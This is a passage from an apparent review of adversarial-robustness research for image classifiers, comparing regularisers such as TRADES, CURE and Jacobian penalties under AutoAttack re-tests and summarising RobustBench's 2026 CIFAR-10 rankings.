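Removing a fifth of the data raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. Other experiments suggest that the hardest images do little to help the network resist attacks. Training only on the 10,000 hardest gave 8.68% robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing, although ordinary training on the same images gave 77.60% clean accuracy. Replacing the labels of the 5,000 hardest with random ones barely changed the robust accuracy of a network trained on the full set.

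Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training memorises these images. As further evidence, they report that a network trained without the 5,000 hardest images classified none of them correctly under attack, while one trained with them classified up to 100% of them correctly. The zero is less striking because they selected images that were often misclassified. They also prove that hard images reduce robust accuracy, but the proof assumes that such images contain no features that survive an attack, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

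Removing images is a crude remedy, because removing more than about 20% of the data began to hurt performance and the best share depended on the perturbation budget. When Lee and colleagues instead smoothed the labels of the hardest images by about a tenth, robust accuracy rose by a similar amount and clean accuracy fell only marginally. Smoothing the labels of the easiest images lowered robust accuracy. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing, therefore smooths labels more for harder images, without a cut-off. They report that it improves robustness across several datasets and training algorithms.

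Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, recommend nearly the opposite for whole classes. Adversarially trained networks are much less robust on some classes than on others, and sharper labels increase the weak classes' influence on training. In a first experiment on CIFAR-10, they compared uniform smoothing of 0.2 with smoothing of 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. The varied smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 24.2% to 30.2% on one of the two weakest classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the other, while the average over all classes rose only from 52.12% to 52.36%. Their full method adjusts the sharpness of a teacher network's labels during training, according to how badly the student network is doing on each class.

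Lee and colleagues want higher average robust accuracy and treat a hard image as a probable outlier, whereas Zhao and colleagues want to protect the weakest class and treat its difficulty as a reason to train on it more. Their recommendations conflict for a hard image in a hard class. Such images are probably common, since a class is hard largely because the network misclassifies many of its images.

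## The defences compared under the same attacks

Researchers tested the six kinds of regulariser on different datasets, networks and budgets, so the published accuracies can't be used to rank them. The table compares representatives of each kind with ordinary adversarial training. "Claimed" is the robust accuracy in the original paper. "Re-test" is the accuracy of the same network under a stronger attack. Croce and Hein measured it with AutoAttack in every case except logit squeezing.

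| Defence | Quantity constrained | Perturbed images in training | Dataset and budget | Clean (%) | Claimed (%) | Re-test (%) | Training cost | Comparable with the first row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Loss on perturbed images | Yes | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | About 8 times ordinary training | – |
| Gradient penalty, Swin Transformer | Loss gradient at the clean image | No | ImageNet, 4/255 | 77.78 | 51.58 | None (claim uses AutoAttack) | 2.5 times ordinary training | No: dataset, network, budget |
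| CURE | Change in the loss gradient | In the penalty only | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.11 | 41.4 | 38.50 | Two backward passes for the penalty | Roughly: other network |
| LLR | Departure of the loss from linearity | In the penalty only | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.28 | 52.81 | 52.84 | 15 search steps per batch | Roughly: other network |
| LipNeXt | Amplification by each layer | No | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 85.0 | 73.2 | None (claim is certified) | No attack in training | No: network, norm, budget |
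| Prototype loss | Distances between hidden features | Unclear | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 89.16 | 32.32 | 0.28 | 500 epochs in two stages | Roughly: other network |
| TRADES | Difference between clean and perturbed outputs | In the penalty only | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 | Ten-step attack per batch | Yes |
| Logit squeezing with noise | Size of the logits | Random noise only | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 90.49 | 52.30 | 40.94 | About a quarter of adversarial training | No: network, no AutoAttack result |

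TRADES is the only defence that shares an architecture with the adversarially trained network. Both were also tested on the same dataset, with the same attack and almost the same budget, so the nine-point lead for TRADES is the cleanest comparison in the table, although the training recipes were not identical.

LipNeXt's 73.2% is guaranteed, but only against changes much smaller than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. The gradient penalty's result is for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, at half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. In the smaller CIFAR-10 experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, accuracy with the penalty was 39.60% under AutoAttack at 8/255, about the same as with CURE. The 40.94% for logit squeezing comes from a longer PGD attack in the original paper, and AutoAttack might well lower it further.

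### How far the published accuracies fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with deterministic outputs. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The exception was LLR, which Qin and others had already tested with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. Defences that randomise the network's output did no better, since accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests.

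On CIFAR-10, 18 of the 28 networks tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or 0.031 lost less than six points, and the other ten lost more than 11. Adversarial training, TRADES and both CURE networks were among the 18. The table below compares some of the other networks and includes AutoAttack's two versions of self-adjusting PGD.

| CIFAR-10 defence | Published (%) | PGD, cross-entropy (%) | PGD, difference of logits ratio (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
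|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | 53.04 | 51.80 | 49.15 | 49.12 |
| Metric learning | 50.03 | 49.65 | 47.44 | 47.41 |
| Feature Scattering | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 26.93 |
| Preset feature centres, no adversarial training | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
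| JARN, which regularises the Jacobian | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Defences that use a loss to separate the hidden features of different classes failed most completely. Metric learning, which also trains on distances between features, dropped by only 2.6 points, so a loss on hidden features does not by itself make a network fail.

Feature Scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training lost 24 to 40 points but still had 27% to 37% accuracy. PGD with cross-entropy did not reveal their weakness, because it left more accuracy than the original papers had reported. Changing the loss to the difference of logits ratio lowered accuracy by a further 27 to 40 points. Square Attack left 59% to 67% accuracy, so a black-box check would not have exposed the problem either.

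How far accuracy falls under AutoAttack also depends on how thorough the original test was. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network with preset feature centres fell by 11.5 points, from 55.0% to 43.48%. CURE's accuracy fell by only 2.9 points but ended five points lower than that network's. Accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore a better basis for ranking defences than the size of the fall.

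Croce and Hein used available networks, asked authors for others and retrained some from released code. Several authors did not reply or could not provide a model, so the networks were not a random sample of published defences. The main results also do not cover logit pairing or label smoothing on its own.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, tested whether a different set of attacks would find many adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. Their program builds a set by repeatedly adding the attack and step count that make the network misclassify the most additional images per step. They built one set for ℓ∞-bounded perturbations and one for ℓ2-bounded perturbations, each using a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and ran them unchanged on 45 leading defences from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses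 AutoAttack.

The new sets of attacks gave the lowest known accuracy for 29 of the 45 defences, but the reductions on CIFAR-10 were tiny, such as from 66.58% to 66.53% and from 60.97% to 60.88%. AutoAttack's figures for conventional adversarially trained networks therefore seem fairly reliable. The check is not fully independent, because the program chose from a pool of attacks that included three of AutoAttack's four.

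### Comparisons on one architecture

A fair test of where a regulariser should act would compare three networks with the same architecture, one regularised at the input, one at a hidden layer and one at the output, under the same attack. Such studies seem rare, and most comparisons with a fixed architecture cover only one or two of these places.

RobustBench offers an approximate substitute. Many of its CIFAR-10 entries use a WideResNet-34-10 (34 layers, ten times the basic width) and no extra training images. The table compares some of them under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, or 0.031 for TRADES.

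| WideResNet-34-10 entry | Year | What training adds or constrains | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled KL loss | 2024 | Output probabilities | 85.31 | 57.09 |
| Low temperature distillation | 2021 | Softened labels | 85.21 | 56.94 |
| TRADES | 2019 | Output probabilities | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2019 | Hidden layers | 87.80 | 49.12 |
| Metric learning | 2019 | Hidden features | 86.21 | 47.41 |
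| Adversarial training | 2018 | Nothing further | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| JARN | 2020 | Jacobian | 93.79 | 0.26 |

Among the three 2019 entries, the output regulariser scores four to six points higher than the two hidden-layer methods but loses some clean accuracy. The 2021 and 2024 entries score higher still, but training recipes had also improved by then. The table suggests that constraining the output works well with adversarial training, but it does not isolate the regulariser's effect from the other differences between the entries.

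The closest comparison on RobustBench for an input regulariser uses an 18-layer residual network and fast training. GradAlign had 43.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.21% for FGSM training from a random start. Its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower, at 79.84%. These figures barely reflect GradAlign's main benefit, which is to prevent one-step training from collapsing at larger budgets.

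Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, though it compared only a gradient penalty and adversarial training. Besides the AutoAttack tests, they ran 100-step PGD on both Swin Transformers at many budgets up to 32/255. The penalised network's accuracy was never more than 10 points below that of the adversarially trained one. Since accuracy falls towards zero at large budgets, a gap under 10 points is weaker evidence of similar robustness there than at 4/255.

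They also measured the loss gradient in public networks trained by other groups. Its average ℓ1 norm was 3,892 in an undefended Swin Transformer and 37 in an adversarially trained one, so adversarial training greatly reduces the quantity that the penalty targets directly. In the adversarially trained network, the norm averaged 11 on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 on images where it succeeded.

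A small gradient does not prove robustness, though. An undefended ResNet-50 had 0.25% accuracy under the same PGD attack, and the gradient averaged only 0.03 at the images it still classified correctly. AutoAttack then reduced accuracy to zero, so PGD had probably failed on those images because the gradient was too small.

The choice of norm for a Jacobian penalty has no clear effect on robustness. When Tsyganov and colleagues penalised the spectral and infinity norms on TinyImageNet, accuracy under two-step PGD was 20.0% and 19.7%, slightly lower than without a penalty. Only their own two-to-infinity norm made a visible difference, and only under this very weak attack.

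Penalising each layer's Jacobian separately constrains the network more than penalising the Jacobian from input to output. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) cites several reports that the layer-by-layer version reduced clean accuracy and improved robustness only marginally. These reports favour the end-to-end penalty, but they date from 2014 to 2017, before AutoAttack existed.

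Yang and colleagues compared several regularisers on one 18-layer residual network under 20-step PGD, with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, and found their own method best in both norms. They also tested it with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and a dataset of house numbers. They focused on different kinds of gradient penalty, so their results do not show whether it is best to regularise the input, the hidden layers or the output.

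### Combining regularisers

If regularisers at different places in a network protected against different adversarial examples, their gains should roughly add up. On CIFAR-10, Jakubovitz and Giryes found that the combined gain was more than the sum of the separate gains. Adversarial training alone increased the average DeepFool perturbation by 0.02 percentage points of the image's length, the Jacobian penalty alone increased it by 2.21, and the two together increased it by 4.82. On MNIST, the combined gain was almost exactly the sum. Both results come from a weak test, however.

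They also found that the Jacobian penalty worked best when applied at the original images. Applying it at perturbed images, or at points where the Jacobian was largest, took more computation and gave worse results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did gain from applying a gradient penalty at adversarial inputs, but only 0.37 points.

*Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory* (2023) argues for combining Jacobian regularisation with adversarial training, based on measurements inside a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The loss gradient at adversarial inputs was smaller after training with a Jacobian penalty than after PGD adversarial training. The paper also compared the gradients for clean and perturbed images at each layer, and concluded that the Jacobian penalty tends to suppress the gradient as it propagates back from the output. This would complement adversarial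 training if the smaller gradient reflected a flatter decision function and not just smaller logits, but the measurements alone cannot establish that.

*Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) combines a penalty on the Jacobian's norm with one on selected parts of the input gradient, partly to make the network's predictions easier to interpret. Both penalties constrain derivatives with respect to the input, so there is little reason to expect their benefits to be independent.

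The gains from the Parseval constraint and adversarial training were clearly not additive, because the constraint hardly helped adversarially trained networks against the larger perturbations.

You and Lee's quadratic bound, which constrains the logits, gives the best evidence that input-side and output-side regularisers can help each other. Under AutoAttack, it added 1.8 points to N-FGSM and about as much to GradAlign and ELLE-A, which already keep the loss nearly linear by penalising curvature. The gains are modest, but they come from one group using one architecture and a strong attack.

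### Two explanations of success

The results do not support a general rule that regularisers work better in some parts of the network than in others. The variation within each part is larger than any consistent difference between parts. At the input, the same gradient penalty worked on a ResNet-50 with smooth activations but largely failed with ReLU. In the hidden layers, latent adversarial training withstood the attacks, but the prototype loss did not. At the output, TRADES withstood them, while the released ImageNet network with logit pairing failed, though it was tested on a harder dataset and at twice the budget.

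Training on perturbed images explains more of the difference between the defences. The clearest evidence is that the defence with preset feature centres was robust only when combined with adversarial training. TRADES, CURE and LLR also use perturbed images, though only in their penalties. JARN's clean accuracy of 93.79% is close to that of an undefended network, which suggests that JARN used little or no adversarial training.

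However, training on perturbed images is not enough. The collapsed one-step networks, the unstable TRADES runs on CIFAR-100 and the released logit-pairing network all used such images.

Defences do not always need adversarially perturbed images. The gradient penalty on a Swin Transformer used none and came within five points of adversarial training. Logit squeezing with random noise may be another example, but its 40.94% result has not been tested with AutoAttack.

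Certified networks are the strongest exception, since their guarantees do not depend on any attack. LipNeXt's certificates are for small ℓ2 budgets, but RobustBench also lists a network that Zhang and others trained to have provable bounds at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, this five-layer network had 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. This guarantee comes with a low clean accuracy of 44.73%.

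On MNIST, a network from the same work had the highest robust accuracy of any Croce and Hein tested at a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was 93.96% under AutoAttack, and its certified accuracy was 93.32%. Training for a guarantee can therefore match or exceed adversarial training on an easy dataset, but it is far behind on CIFAR-10.

### RobustBench in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench ranked 98 defences and one undefended network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The ranking uses each network's accuracy under AutoAttack, or under another attack if that lowered the accuracy further. The table lists the top five entries, then two more for comparing training methods.

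| Rank | Entry | Network | Generated images | Clean (%) | Best known robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaling-law study | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 2 | MeanSparse, added to the first entry | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.60 | 73.10 |
| 3 | Scaling-law study | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| 4 | Robust Principles | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27 | 71.07 |
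| 5 | Better Diffusion Models | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 9 | Decoupled KL loss | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.16 | 67.73 |
| 10 | Better Diffusion Models | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 |

RobustBench lists each entry's architecture and extra data but not its full training loss, so the ranking only partly shows which regularisers were used. The clearest example in the top ten is the decoupled KL loss, Cui and others' revision of the TRADES loss. It scores 0.42 points higher than the tenth entry, which has the same architecture and number of generated images. Without generated images, the decoupled KL loss reached 57.09% on a slightly deeper network, so the extra data seems to add about ten points, far more than the lead over the tenth entry.

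The larger scaling-law network is also 2.1 points more robust than the smaller one when both use 300 million generated images. Other high-ranking entries combine separate networks to recover clean accuracy. The sixth, for example, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy.

MeanSparse, in second and seventh place, is applied to the hidden layers after adversarial training and suppresses small variations of each feature around its mean. The second entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. A version of PGD adapted to use a more helpful gradient for the added operation reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the original network. The seventh entry fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% for the network without the operation. The rankings so far show no gain in robustness from MeanSparse, and AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of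 an unusual hidden-layer defence by two or three points.

The older regularisers rank much lower. TRADES is 67th, LLR 69th, latent adversarial training 76th and CURE 87th. The prototype loss and JARN are 96th and 97th, just above a clustering defence with 0.00% accuracy and the undefended network.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reported the leading results of 2024 for ImageNet at 4/255. An adversarially trained large Swin Transformer had 78.53% clean accuracy and 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack. Under the same attack, the base-size version had 56.16% accuracy and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 34.96%.
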